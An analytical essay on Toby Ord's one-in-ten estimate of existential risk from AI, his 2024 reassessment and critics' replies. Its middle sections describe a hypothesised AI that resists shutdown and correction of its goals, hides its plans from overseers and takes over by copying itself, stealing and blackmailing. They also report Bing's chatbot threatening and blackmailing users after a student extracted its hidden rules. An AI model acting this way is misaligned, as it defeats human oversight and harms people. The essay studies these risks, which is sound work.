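# Toby Ord's one-in-ten estimate of existential risk from AI, and his 2024 reassessment of it

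## How the 2020 one-in-ten figure was built

Toby Ord is a philosopher at Oxford University and a co-founder of effective altruism, a movement whose members use reason and evidence to work out how to help others as much as possible. In March 2020 he published *The Precipice*, a book about the dangers that could cut off humanity's future. It includes a table of his estimates of the chance that each danger will do so in the next hundred years. The largest was one in ten, for unaligned artificial intelligence, which roughly means AI whose goals are not humanity's. Ord returned to the subject in a February 2024 talk, after AI had developed in ways the book had not described.

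The table gives chances of an existential catastrophe, which Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would do that, and so would a collapse of civilisation with no recovery or a dystopia that nobody could ever escape. Existential risk is the chance of such an event, so it is at least as large as the chance of extinction, and Ord thinks the difference matters for AI. He also dates a catastrophe to when humanity loses its potential, which may be long before anyone dies. If people lose control of their future to a machine in 2090 and live on under it for a thousand years, the catastrophe falls in 2090.

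Ord could use humanity's track record to estimate natural risks. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries, and he explained in the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), a podcast episode about his book, that a species facing much more than a 1 in 1,000 natural risk per century would probably not have lasted that long. There is no such record for a technology that nobody has built yet, so he had to rely on judgement for the AI figure.

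The estimate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI agents that outperform humans at almost every task. An agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment to bring about some outcome. Ord named the combination of deep learning (training large artificial neural networks) and reinforcement learning as one leading route to AGI. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives reward or punishment for its actions, and training pushes it towards whatever earns more reward.

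Ord's examples were systems that learned to play games. In 2017 DeepMind built AlphaZero, which taught itself chess from scratch and went from novice to grandmaster in four hours. The same algorithm then learned Go and far surpassed the best humans within eight hours. Researchers had already designed an algorithm in 2015 that learned dozens of different Atari video games from only the score and the raw pixels on the screen. Ord called the Atari players a proof of concept for general agents, because they learned to control many different worlds from visual input. None of these systems learned from human writing, and the rise of systems that do prompted much of the 2024 reassessment.

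### The chance of AGI

Ord gave the arithmetic most plainly when he told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, a podcast interview from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that he saw about a 50% chance of humanity creating something more intelligent than itself this century, and then an 80% chance of its coming through that transition still in charge of its future. The second number leaves a one-in-five conditional risk, that is, the risk given that somebody builds AGI:

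P(catastrophe from AI) = P(AGI) × P(catastrophe, given AGI) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

Multiplying only these two numbers treats the chance of an AI catastrophe without AGI as too small to matter.

Ord took the one-in-two figure mostly from the overall view of the expert community, which he says in the book is his starting point. He added in the interview that surveys of the public give about the same answer, as does his own knowledge of the field (his first degree was in computer science). He thought anyone with a wildly different number would have to explain why.

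Ord used a 2016 survey by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, published in 2017 as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The team invited 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 responded. The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which the team defined as reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three points on a curve of probability against time. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The average passed 10% after 9 years and 50% after 45, which gives the dates in Ord's book, 2025 and 2061.

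Ord's century runs to about 2120, almost sixty years past the date at which the average curve crosses 50%. A cumulative probability cannot fall, so the same answers imply a chance of more than one in two by 2120. How much more depends on the shape of the curve. As a rough illustration, if the yearly chance were constant and the cumulative probability reached 50% after 45 years, it would reach about 80% after 104. It would also be 13% after 9 years, close to what the researchers said. On this question, one in two was therefore cautious in the sense of being low, though people use such words in different ways. Ord recalls a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico where everyone agreed to make "conservative assumptions" about AI progress, but half meant that progress might be slow and half meant that the danger might come early.

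Some respondents to the same survey were instead asked about the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues regard the two questions as logically similar, yet the average forecast for this one reached 50% only after 122 years, in 2138. That forecast alone would put the chance by 2120 a little below one half. Ord reports the discrepancy in a note and concedes that the estimate may be unstable. Other results also suggested instability. Respondents who had done their first degrees in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, and those who had done them in North America expected it in 74. Forecasts also differed depending on whether respondents were asked to give a year for a set probability or a probability for a set year.

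Most other polls of the period put the date for a 50% chance of human-level AI well within the century Ord considered. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance by around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Their definition was easier to meet, since it required only that a machine do most human professions as well as a typical person. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from late 2019, just before Ord's book came out, with wording closer to that of the survey run in 2016. In aggregate, its machine-learning researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. A small group who had also answered in 2016 moved their date from 2062 to 2076, but the shift was not statistically significant.

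So one in two is near the low end of what these averages support, and only the labour question gives a lower figure. Whether researchers can forecast AGI at all is a separate question. Ord told readers to treat the survey more as a measure of what experts find plausible than of when AGI will arrive.

### The chance of catastrophe, given AGI

The one in five is much more Ord's own estimate. It rests on an argument about how a certain kind of machine would behave, which starts from the position of humans today. Humans, unlike chimpanzees and blackbirds, control their own future because of their intelligence and, with it, their ability to communicate, learn and work in teams. If we build an AGI, we will no longer be the most intelligent thing on Earth, and Ord says we should expect to lose control as well unless we have a very good plan for keeping it.

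The natural plan is to give the machine goals that match ours, and working out how to do so is called the alignment problem. In reinforcement learning, the reward function sets the goals by specifying which acts and states earn reward. Designers can write one by hand, as with the score of a game, or let the system infer one from demonstrations. For example, an AI learning to fly a drone can watch an expert and work out that flying too close to obstacles is bad. Ord thinks that neither method scales up to human values, because they are too complex and subtle to write down and nobody is close to being able to infer them in full from behaviour. People also disagree with one another, change their minds and are often unsure what they value. Any near-term attempt would therefore produce a flawed copy of human values with important parts missing, and the more capable the system, the more the world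 it built would differ from the one people wanted. This would happen even if developers were trying to match human values, and some may instead want to win a war or make money.

Ord argues that a sufficiently intelligent system would anticipate attempts to switch it off. A machine that maximises reward gets less of it when it is off, so it has a reason to stay on even without fear or an urge to survive. It would also resist changes to its reward function, since a changed version of itself would get less of what it now counts as reward. It would seek more computing power, money and human help, because these are useful for almost anything. Philosophers call such aims instrumental goals because they are means to many different ends. Taking control away from humans would serve all of them at once, and since humans would object, the system would have reason to hide its plans until humans could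 no longer stop it.

In Ord's scenario, the machine notices that its goals differ from ours. This is his reply to some sceptics, who joke that it is clever enough to take over the world but too stupid to notice that nobody wanted it to. The mismatch gives the machine a motive for deceit, and researchers do not yet know how to build a system that would revise its own goals on noticing the mismatch.

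Ord illustrates how a takeover could happen with one path, which he means as a lower bound on what is possible. The system gets onto the internet and hides thousands of copies of itself on insecure computers. It takes over millions more machines and uses them to steal money, then pays, blackmails or persuades people to help it. By then it is as strong as a large criminal organisation and much harder to get rid of. Human hackers and criminals have already done each of these things. Ord admits that the last step, from there to power over everybody, is more speculative. He suggests it could happen through self-improvement, new weapons or the manipulation of world leaders. He also points out that Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan each started with the power of one person and gained a large share of the world's power by persuading others to fight for them, without needing physical strength.

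Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he was not claiming AI as an extinction risk. He said that even an AI that went badly wrong might not want to kill everyone, since humans could be the most interesting thing within its reach. Even if humans survived, they would have lost their future, which is enough for an existential catastrophe.

Two features of this argument matter for everything that came later. First, it is about agents. In the same interview, Ord said he would be a lot less worried about a highly intelligent system that only answered questions, provided nobody could or would turn it into an agent. Second, it doesn't produce a probability, so a reader could accept every step and estimate the risk at 5% or at 60%.

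Ord based the 20% partly on the views of people who work on alignment, who were finding the problem extremely hard and were "not that hopeful". He also based it partly on a view about the burden of proof. A common scientific attitude is to start with a tiny probability for any radical claim and require its proponents to justify raising it. Ord rejected that approach here. If experts gave even odds that a machine would outstrip humanity, he saw no reason to start from near certainty that humans would stay in control, and he suggested that a reasonable starting chance of their losing control might lie anywhere between 5% and 95%.

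Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, objected that if ignorance is grounds for worry, we should worry most about whatever we know least about, and there is no end to such things. Ord agreed that something has to limit the worry. He thinks the parallel with humanity's own rise and the argument from instrumental goals do so for AI, and he would be a lot less concerned without them. That seems a fair answer, but it depends heavily on the parallel and on AI being the kind of machine that has such goals.

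Koehler also suggested that an obvious danger tends to be avoided, since nobody would finish building a machine they expected to ruin them. Ord doubted that the danger would ever be obvious enough, because estimates of it will vary and the developers who go ahead will tend to be those with the lowest estimates. Some may knowingly accept a 20% chance of disaster under strong military or commercial pressure, as governments accepted the hazards of nuclear arsenals.

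Ord followed the experts on the first factor, but the 2016 survey gives much less support to his one in five for the second. Grace and colleagues asked about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, and the median estimates were 5% for an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" and 20% for an extremely good one. Ord finds it remarkable that half of the leading researchers in a field would put at least a one in twenty chance on its final goal being that bad, and he uses this to show that the concern is not a fringe position. But the question was about what happens once such machines exist, so the 5% should be compared with his 20%, which is four times as high. The comparison is loose, because "extremely bad" is not the same as an existential catastrophe and the median doesn't reflect the much higher numbers some researchers gave.

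### What kind of number it is

Ord's one-in-ten figure is a degree of belief that cannot be checked against a frequency, and he does not claim to have calculated it from the evidence in the chapter. He published it because he felt it would be almost irresponsible to write a whole book on these dangers and describe them only as "serious" or "severe", words that one reader would take to mean one in a million and another one in ten. In the caption to the table, he says that the estimates show the right order of magnitude but that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For AI, that means about 3% to 30%.

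Michael Aird, a researcher who wrote a series of commentaries on the book, found even that surprisingly confident for such a subject. Ord's remarks elsewhere are looser. He told Wiblin and colleagues that a critic who said 2% would not be all that far from him, and in the book he says much the same of a critic who says one in a hundred, because he thinks it takes little evidence to move a person from one figure to the other. Going from 10% to 1% means going from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 1 to 99, which takes evidence that is eleven times as probable if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. For 2% the ratio is between five and six. Ord also explained that the 10% is an average over a broad range of values that a much better informed person might settle on, so he expected it to move more than his other figures as evidence came in.

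Those other figures give the AI estimate its place in the book.

| Source of the risk | Ord's chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
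| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

AI makes up more than half of the total. Ord built his nuclear estimate the same way, by multiplying a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war by a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. The AI figure is ten times as high on each factor, and so a hundred times as high overall. Much of that gap comes from differences in what people know. Researchers have studied nuclear winter for decades, and those now working on it do not say that it would wipe out humanity, whereas nobody has comparable grounds for reassurance about AGI. Ord agreed with Koehler's suggestion that his estimates are higher for more unprecedented dangers.

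### What the figure already includes

Ord writes in the book that his estimates, including the one in ten for AI, allow for the possibility that "we get our act together and start taking these risks very seriously". In the interview he gave a separate business-as-usual figure of about one in three for all risks combined, twice the published total of one in six. He compared the one in six to Russian roulette: as things stood there were two bullets in the gun, and he expected humanity to take one out. He thought that as AI and biotechnology matured, signs of their power that people could not ignore, and probably some near misses, would lead people to take the risks seriously.

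Ord did not split his one-in-three business-as-usual estimate by cause, so there is no such figure for AI alone. He had already factored a good deal of future effort into the one in ten. A new safety institute or law is therefore a reason to lower that estimate only if it is more than he expected in 2020, and a weak response is a reason to raise it. He preferred to estimate this way because an ordinary probability is a best guess at what will happen, and because "business as usual" is hard to define.

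The other uncertainty is about which disasters the ten percent covers. Aird pointed out that Ord never says precisely what he means by "unaligned AI", and listed five things that he might have in mind:

- systems that do not even try to do what their operators want;
- systems that try and make a catastrophic mistake;
- systems that serve their operators faithfully, where the operators are malicious or hungry for power;
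- systems that promote what humanity thinks it values and miss what it really does, or should;
- systems with no goals of their own that do harm by changing the situation around them, for instance by unsettling nuclear deterrence.

Most of the chapter is about an AI seizing control, which Ord finds the most plausible existential risk from AI. He also mentions people gradually handing over power to machines, and the deliberate misuse of very powerful systems. He does not say whether the estimate includes these two risks, and his table of estimates has no other row for AI.

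Ord's wording in the interview suggests a broad reading of the figure, since he frames the question as the chance that humanity loses "our whole potential", by any route, after building something smarter than itself. The row's name and the argument behind it suggest a narrower reading that covers only misaligned systems. Aird noted that if the narrower reading is right and the other risks from AI are more than negligible, Ord put the total risk from AI above one in ten.

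## What the 2024 reassessment argued

Ord revisited his estimates in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave on 4 February 2024 at EA Global, an effective altruism conference in the San Francisco Bay Area. The book had come out almost four years earlier, and he had finished writing it well before that, so he was looking back over about five years. He took four risks from the book's table (climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI) and considered only how the chance of an existential catastrophe from each had changed.

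Ord classed one danger from AI as a pandemic risk. Language models such as ChatGPT might teach people with bad intentions how to engineer and release a pathogen, and he thought this would increase the risk from bioterrorism unless developers removed this ability from future systems. His assessment of AI risk therefore leaves out at least one kind of deliberate misuse, which fits the narrow reading of the one-in-ten figure somewhat better than the broad one.

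In the climate part of the talk, Ord drew a distinction that is also useful for AI. He thought climate risk had fallen for two reasons. Humanity was on course to emit much less carbon than in the worst of the standard scenarios, partly because people had acted to cut emissions. Climate scientists had also narrowed their estimate of how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, from a likely range of 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made extreme warming less probable. Ord calls the first change causal, because human action lowered the risk itself, and the second evidential, because people had only learned that the danger was smaller than they feared. He told the audience to expect both kinds of change elsewhere.

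Ord discussed AI under three headings: the move from reinforcement-learning agents to language models, the race between companies, and governance. The first covers four changes and the others cover one each, making six in all.

### Systems that are not agents by default

When Ord wrote the book, the leading work towards AGI was on agents that learned to play games through reinforcement learning. Besides AlphaZero, Ord mentioned AlphaGo, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which had beaten top players at Go, StarCraft and Dota respectively. Training pushed these systems to win whatever their opponents did to stop them. By 2024 the leading systems produced text, images and video. Ord said they were "not (inherently) agents", and that the classic scenario of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which he had used in the book, "doesn't directly apply" to them.

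In the 2020 argument, the machine has a motive to take control because it pursues reward. A system that has only learned to continue a text has no reward to protect, so the argument doesn't apply to it. This should lower the one-in-five conditional risk, though how much depends on how long AI systems continue to learn only to continue text.

Ord did not expect all language models to remain non-agents. He said it looked as though people would be able to make powerful agents out of them. But he argued that they would not have to, and he saw two ways this might help. The first laboratories to reach AGI might build an aligned system that was not an agent and use it to work out safety measures for agents. Alternatively, governments might outlaw advanced agents but still let people benefit from advanced systems that were not agents.

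Both routes depend on someone choosing to act. The laboratories' route works only if non-agent AGI arrives some time before capable agents and the leading laboratory spends that time on safety. The governments' route requires banning something that people could build from products already on sale. In 2020 Ord was relatively calm about systems that only answer questions, provided nobody turned them into agents. By 2024 he no longer relied on that condition, so this change does not remove the book's scenario.

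The reassessment also uses "AGI" differently. In the 2020 estimate, AGI meant an agent, so a "non-agent AGI" would not have counted as AGI. If the term now covers both kinds of system, the chance of AGI goes up and the average danger of an AGI goes down, even if nothing has changed in the world. Ord did not say whether he meant the old figures to apply under the wider meaning.

### Knowing human values and caring about them

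The 2020 chapter treated the complexity of human values as a main obstacle to alignment. Systems that learned from games made the problem look worse, because they had no contact with human values. When Ord retold the argument to 80,000 Hours in 2025, he gave the example of a game-playing system that may learn to make one patch of pixels hit another, where the patches stand for a bullet and a person. It isn't clear that the system is doing anything like killing, any more than a chess program is when it takes a knight.

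Language models have read something like a trillion words of human writing, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell predicted AI systems would. Ord said that a model had probably read more academic ethics than he had, and that almost all fiction consists of people doing things to other people, along with judgements of what they did. This writing gives the systems a great deal of information about human values, and the remaining difficulty is to make them care about those values. In the 2025 interview he said that a model often answers correctly when asked whether an action would upset anyone, or even when asked a question in moral philosophy. He still thought it was a big question whether that knowledge guided what the model did.

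This change therefore also lowers the conditional risk, by making one part of the alignment problem easier. I am cautious about how large that part is. The machine in Ord's 2020 scenario already understands what people want, which is how it notices that its own goals differ. Any system clever enough to take over the world would probably learn a lot about human values eventually, however it was trained.

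Training on text changes when an AI system learns what people value. A developer now has a system that can judge whether a plan would hurt people long before it is powerful enough to carry the plan out, and may be able to train it to act on those judgements. This is an advantage if such training works. If it doesn't, the system ends up as Ord argued in 2020 that it would, knowing what people value but pursuing something else. Training on text also doesn't settle whose values the system should adopt, and in 2020 Ord had counted disagreement between people as a separate obstacle.

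### Fast up to the human level, and then perhaps slower

Ord used three imagined learning curves to explain how language models had changed the likely pace of progress. Each shows ability rising over time towards a narrow band representing the range of human ability.

Yudkowsky had expected AI ability to accelerate through the human range, going from worse than everybody to better than everybody in very little time, because the human level has no special significance for a machine. In Ord's curve for language models, ability climbs even faster but may flatten out when it reaches the human range, because these systems learn from text written at that level. In his third curve, developers then find new kinds of training that go beyond the human level. Ability might then keep rising, but perhaps at the older, slower rate, leaving a kink in the curve where human text stopped helping.

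The reasoning depends on how language models and self-playing Go programs learn. A language model learns by comparing its guess with what a person wrote, so a perfect score means writing as people do. A Go program that plays against itself has an objective measure of success, whether it won, and can keep improving after it has passed every human. Ord allowed that a language model might exceed people in some ways, such as knowing about more subjects than anyone could or writing faster, but he thought that without a new approach it might not beat the best humans in each area.

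This change affects the risk in opposite ways. Faster progress brings AGI closer and leaves less time to prepare, but a pause near the human level would give back some of that time and make a sudden jump less likely. The book's case for acting early rested partly on the possibility of sudden progress. In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control*, an extract from the book published in Nautilus in 2020, Ord wrote that progress might come very suddenly if developers ran the first intelligent systems on thousands of times as much hardware or let them improve their own intelligence. He also thought that preparation might take more than a couple of decades.

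I doubt that a plateau at the human level would be as reassuring as it sounds. Every step but the last in Ord's illustrative route to a takeover is something human criminals have already done. A system as skilled as a good human hacker, running as thousands of fast copies, could attempt all of those steps. The plateau would mainly affect the last step, where Ord relied more on intelligence well beyond ours.

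The plateau was also a conjecture. Ord said that ability "may" level off and progress "might" slow, but he gave no measurements to support either claim. If ability did level off, companies would have a strong reason to add training that doesn't depend on human text. The obvious candidate was reinforcement learning, which had produced the game-playing agents with no grasp of human values. Ord's three more hopeful points about language models are therefore not independent, because the most natural way to get past the plateau could weaken the other two.

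### The price of computing power

Language models improve when developers use far more compute, the computer processing needed to build and run them. Ord said that nobody could therefore still run an AGI laboratory as a nonprofit or as a rich company's side project. Laboratories that had been fairly academic and cautious now depended on corporate partners for compute. In return, those partners wanted products quickly and more say over what the laboratories worked on.

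OpenAI and DeepMind are the clearest cases. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Hasn’t Helped Bing Compete With Google*. DeepMind already belonged to Google's parent company, Alphabet, but operated at some distance from its main business. Alba and Love wrote in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (2023) that people inside the company had typically seen DeepMind as working on ideas that might have no direct use in Google's products. Alphabet had listed DeepMind in its accounts under "Other Bets", a category for investments with less immediate impact. From 2023 it counted DeepMind in its corporate costs, to reflect the use of DeepMind's technology in other parts of the business.

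This bears on the part of the 2020 argument that concerns the developers' character. If the laboratories most worried about safety need money from companies that worry less, more of the work will happen under commercial pressure, which raises the risk.

The need for expensive compute, which weakened the laboratories, may also have strengthened regulators, though Ord did not make this connection. A government can do little to restrict a technology that anyone can develop on a cheap computer, but it can do more when the technology needs enormous numbers of specialised chips. The first event in Ord's account of governance is a US government attempt to control those chips.

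### Bing and the race between the largest companies

People who worried about AGI had long known that a race to build it might lead developers to cut corners on safety. Ord said that in the first years after the book, the race was mostly between OpenAI and DeepMind, and then Anthropic joined. In 2023 it became a race between the largest companies on Earth. Microsoft saw a chance to use OpenAI's technology to compete with Google's search engine, the source of most of Google's income, and in February it released a chatbot within its own search engine, Bing.

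Microsoft first offered the chatbot to a limited group of testers. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, got it to reveal what looked like its internal rules and its codename, Sydney, and posted them online. TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* recounts that when he later asked the chatbot what it knew about him, it correctly listed public details about him and called him a potential threat to its "integrity and confidentiality". My Modern Met reproduced his post saying that the chatbot had found out about his earlier one.

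Ord picked out two cases without naming the people involved. In one, Bing's chatbot threatened revenge on a journalist over a negative story. The journalist was probably Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press, whose report NBC DFW ran as *Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler*. In a long conversation, the chatbot complained about earlier coverage of its mistakes and threatened to expose him for spreading falsehoods about it. It also compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, and claimed to have evidence tying him to a murder in the 1990s.

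The other was a threat to kill an AI ethics researcher, which matches what happened to Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor. According to TIME, the chatbot told him it could blackmail, hack and ruin him, then deleted its messages. Lazar wrote in a post about the episode that the chatbot threatened to kill him.

Ord said the system was simulating a character who seeks revenge, and wasn't really an agent or trying to take revenge itself. But he also said it was systematically doing things that would have been threats of vengeance if a human had done them.

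"Systematically" is open to argument. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, said the company knew of "literally a handful of examples" among the million testers it had by then, according to WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023). Microsoft blamed conversations of fifteen or more questions, which it said could confuse the model, in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, and soon limited their length. The Associated Press, however, found that the chatbot turned defensive after only a handful of questions about its past errors. I think the behaviour was rare across all users but easy to bring out with certain subjects, since several people got much the same thing in separate conversations.

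The episode bears on two of Ord's changes. It shows the gap between knowing and caring in a real product, because the model threatened people even though its training text must have included countless judgements that doing so is wrong. It also shows the effects of racing between companies. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the Associated Press that OpenAI had done a decent job of filtering ChatGPT and that it was "utterly bizarre" for Microsoft to have removed those guardrails. He also told WHYY that a company that tries to anticipate every kind of interaction may take so long that a competitor undercuts it.

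However, Jordi Ribas, who ran Bing, told the Associated Press that Microsoft had obtained the underlying OpenAI technology more than a year earlier and held it back because it was not accurate enough for search. Microsoft had been testing for accuracy, and the hostility seems to have surprised the company.

Ord said that Microsoft tamed the chatbot and ended up with a real challenge to Google in search, but the market figures don't support the claim about search. Bing finished 2023 with 3.4% of the world's searches, up less than one percentage point since Microsoft added the chatbot, according to the Irish Examiner's *ChatGPT fails to gain market share for Microsoft’s Bing*. Google had 91.6%.

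But a race depends on what the companies in it believe, and Google behaved as if the threat were real. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Brain, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said this would significantly speed up its progress. Google DeepMind (2023) announced that the merger would also help it develop more capable systems "safely and responsibly". Alba and Love described the merger as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind. They also mentioned complaints from Google workers that the company was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up.

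Ord had three worries about the new race. He thought big technology companies understood the risks from advanced AI less well than the laboratories did, and might push the laboratories into riskier releases. The companies might also lobby against helpful regulation, and they might make it harder for a laboratory to stop if it thought a system was becoming too dangerous. In his 2020 reply to Koehler, Ord had said that the developers least worried about the danger would be the ones to go ahead. The third worry adds to this. If a laboratory has to persuade a much larger company before it can stop, the decision may no longer lie with the people who are most worried.

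### Sixteen months of government attention

When Ord finished the book, the public had taken some interest in AI, especially after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and the US government had talked about a race with China without doing much. He dated the change from October 2022. The main events in Ord's account are these:

- **October 2022:** the US government introduced export controls to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China and to delay a Chinese chip industry.
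- **November 2022 to early 2023:** OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Bing's chatbot and GPT-4 followed. Public awareness and concern rose quickly.
- **May 2023:** Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, voiced deep concern about what they had helped to create. Later that month they and many other prominent people in AI signed a statement that addressing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, soon made a similar statement.
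- **October and November 2023:** President Biden signed an executive order on the safety of the most advanced systems. The UK held the first of a series of international meetings, at which 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration. Both governments then launched AI safety institutes.

Ord called this an amazing shift in the Overton window, the range of ideas that people in public life treat as respectable. In the extract from his book in Nautilus, he had written that those who urged caution typically suggested research on alignment, "not government regulation". Four years later, he described the need for national and international regulation as a standard position among many leaders in AI and politics.

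These events affect the part of the estimate that covers how well humanity responds, and Ord counted them as plainly good. I find them harder to weigh. Most are statements, meetings and new bodies, which won't change what companies do without further steps. The export controls did change what companies could sell, but the US imposed them to hold back a rival country. Ord took them as a sign that the US was serious about controlling access to compute, which seems right, though a government may want that control in order to win a race.

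Ord had already allowed for much of this response in his one-in-ten estimate, so it lowers the estimate only if it was faster or stronger than he expected. The word "amazing" suggests that it was.

His remarks about Covid in the same talk support the opposite conclusion. He had expected humanity to unite against a clear and present danger. The pandemic brought some unity, but after a few months opinion split along the usual national and political lines. Biosecurity experts had expected governments to overspend on defences for a while and then lose interest, but spending in the UK and the US was disappointingly weak from the start. Ord did not apply that lesson to AI, where the surge of interest he was judging was only sixteen months old.

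### Which changes altered the risk, and which revealed it

Ord did not sort the AI changes into causal and evidential ones in the talk, but he came close in his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He described text training and the lack of agency by default as "real gifts". He said nobody had pursued them for safety's sake, and that they had turned out to be the easiest way to build capable systems. He thought the biggest effects on safety so far had come from such accidents of the technology, and that people didn't recognise this enough.

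By that account, the points about agency, values and the plateau are evidence about what the technology was like all along, while the race and the government response are things people did. Compute belongs to both groups, since researchers discovered how much of it language models need and then made deals to get it. Ord gave only a joint verdict on the four language-model changes, so their directions in the table are based on how he described each one.

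| Change | Part of the 2020 argument | Direction of risk | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading systems are not agents by default | Motive to seize control | Down | Evidential |
| Models learn about human values from text | Getting human values into a machine | Down | Evidential |
| Text training lifts ability fast, perhaps only to the human level | Timing of AGI and speed beyond it | Up and down | Evidential |
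| Laboratories depend on corporate partners for compute | Caution of developers | Up | Both |
| The race spreads to the largest companies | Caution of developers, ability to stop | Up | Causal |
| The public and governments take notice | Humanity's response | Down | Causal |

So the good news about the technology was mostly luck. Of the changes people caused, the commercial ones made things worse and the political ones made things better.

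The one-in-ten figure is a best guess at what will happen, so discoveries and actions should both move it to the extent that they were surprising. The distinction between them does affect how long a change is likely to last. Governments can repeal a rule, and companies can agree to slow down. A discovery about the easiest way to build AI holds only as long as that way stays the easiest.

### Why there was no new number

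Ord summed up the AI part of the talk by saying that the shift to language models had had "quite mixed effects", because the racing was bad but the improved governance was good. He saw "no clear direction for the overall risk". He knew his audience would want new figures, but he declined to give any because the old ones were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had "moved that far".

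If Ord rounds to the nearest factor of ten, anything between about 3% and 32% becomes one in ten. Some entries in his table are more precise, such as the one in thirty for engineered pandemics. But even on a scale of one in three, one in ten and one in thirty, any figure from about 6% to 18% would round to one in ten. The risk could therefore have risen or fallen by more than a third since 2020 without changing the published number.

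Ord was more definite about climate change and nuclear war because the changes he listed for each pointed the same way. Both of his climate updates lowered the risk. He said the risk of nuclear war had been raised by the Russian invasion of Ukraine, the coming expiry of the last major arms treaty between the US and Russia, and a collapse in funding for work on arms control. The changes he listed for AI point in different directions, so whether the risk rose or fell overall depends on their sizes, which he didn't give.

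A made-up example shows how much depends on them. Suppose the helpful changes together cut the risk by a third, from 10% to just under 7%. If the harmful changes then raise it by a quarter, it ends up at about 8%. If they raise it by half, it returns to 10%, and if they double it, it reaches about 13%. Ord gave no reason in the talk to favour one of these outcomes over the others. He considered all six changes together and judged that they had "no clear direction", but he did not claim to have calculated this. It is a weaker claim than that the changes cancel out. When 80,000 Hours asked him in 2025 whether the one in ten had drifted up or down, he said he wasn't sure.

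He also did not update the chance of AGI, one of the two numbers he had multiplied to get his original estimate. This is surprising, because his own account of the five years gives reasons to change it. He said in the 2025 interview that AlphaZero could play three board games but nothing that involved chance or hidden information, whereas people can talk to a language model about any topic. He guessed that language models were thousands of times more general. Such progress would normally make AGI within the century look more likely, unless the plateau is real and lasts for decades. Without a new figure for the chance of AGI, nobody can tell from the talk whether Ord thought that an AGI, once built, had become less dangerous than he believed in 2020.

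## The case that the risk is far below one in ten

Ord multiplied a one-in-two chance of AGI this century by a one-in-five chance of catastrophe once it exists, so a critic can bring the result down by lowering either number. To reach one in a hundred with the other number unchanged, the chance of AGI would have to be 5% or the conditional risk 2%. The critics discussed here mostly argue for a lower conditional risk. Some thought in 2020 that Ord's argument for the one in five had gaps. Others argue that language models have since made the machine he feared unlikely.

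### Fodor's four steps

In 2020 James Fodor, an effective altruist from outside the AI safety field, published a critique of Ord's book that put the risk from unaligned AI at one in 2,000. He complained that Ord's estimate was impossible to check because Ord never explained how he reached it. Fodor broke his own estimate into four steps and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier ones have happened: someone builds AGI, it gains the power to dominate humanity, it has a reason to do so, and the result is human extinction or permanent rule by the AGI.

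He agreed with Ord on the first step and gave it even odds, but he had much less respect for the experts than Ord did. AI researchers had badly overrated symbolic programs in the 1950s and 1960s and expert systems in the 1980s, and their training doesn't teach them to forecast technology. He also thought Ord had made too much of the Atari-playing systems, since an Atari game allows only a few actions, shows the player everything, and keeps score.

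Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that game-playing systems had already overcome all of these limits except the need for a clear score, and he expected AI to work well without one within five years. In March 2023 he added that ChatGPT had shown he was right. ChatGPT also weakens Fodor's complaint that deep learning was tied to single tasks. But Fodor had already given AGI a 50% chance, so none of this affects his total. The 200-fold gap between his estimate and Ord's comes entirely from the risk of existential catastrophe if AGI is developed, which is one in a thousand on Fodor's numbers.

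On the second step, Fodor denied that humans owe their power to intelligence. Human intelligence has hardly changed in 10,000 years, while human power has grown enormously through cooperation and accumulated knowledge. He made the same point about Ord's examples of Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan, who were not the greatest minds of their generation and rose by taking over existing power structures through loyalty and fear. Fodor doubted that a machine without a body could inspire either. If it worked through human agents, it would have to stop them from seizing power for themselves.

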